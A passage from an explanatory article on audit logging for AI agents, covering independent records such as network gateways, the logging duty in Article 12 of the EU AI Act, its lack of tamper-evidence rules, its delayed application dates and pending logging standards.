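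It doesn't suit a blocklist either, because a malicious website will serve an agent that has no receipt. For a blocklist, the second record has to come from something the agent must pass through, such as the company's network gateway. Zhao counts a gateway as independent if another team runs it, which is reasonable when the auditor suspects a careless team, but much less so when the auditor suspects the whole company.

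### Article 12 of the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act requires some operators' systems to produce logs, but it requires much less of them than these designs do. According to the European Commission's *Article 12*, high-risk systems must "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" throughout their lifetime. The logs must cover events relevant to identifying risks and substantial changes, and to monitoring the system in use. The article is most detailed about remote biometric identification, where logs must include the period of use, the database searched, the data that matched and the people who verified the result.

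Article 12 does not require hashes, signatures or any other cryptographic protection against later changes. It also doesn't specify who should write the log, so an ordinary file that the operator can edit could satisfy its wording. Zhao similarly objects that the article doesn't specify which records would settle a particular claim.

The duty does not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July. According to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026), the high-risk rules will now apply from December 2, 2027 to standalone systems and from August 2, 2028 to AI built into regulated products. Whether an agent counts as high-risk depends on its use, so many coding agents may never fall under the article.

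The delay gives standards bodies time to publish detailed rules. A company that follows the finished standards will be legally presumed to comply, so a standard that called for tamper-evident logs could matter more in practice than the article's wording. According to Zhao, in late September an international standard on AI logging had reached its final draft and a European one was awaiting approval.
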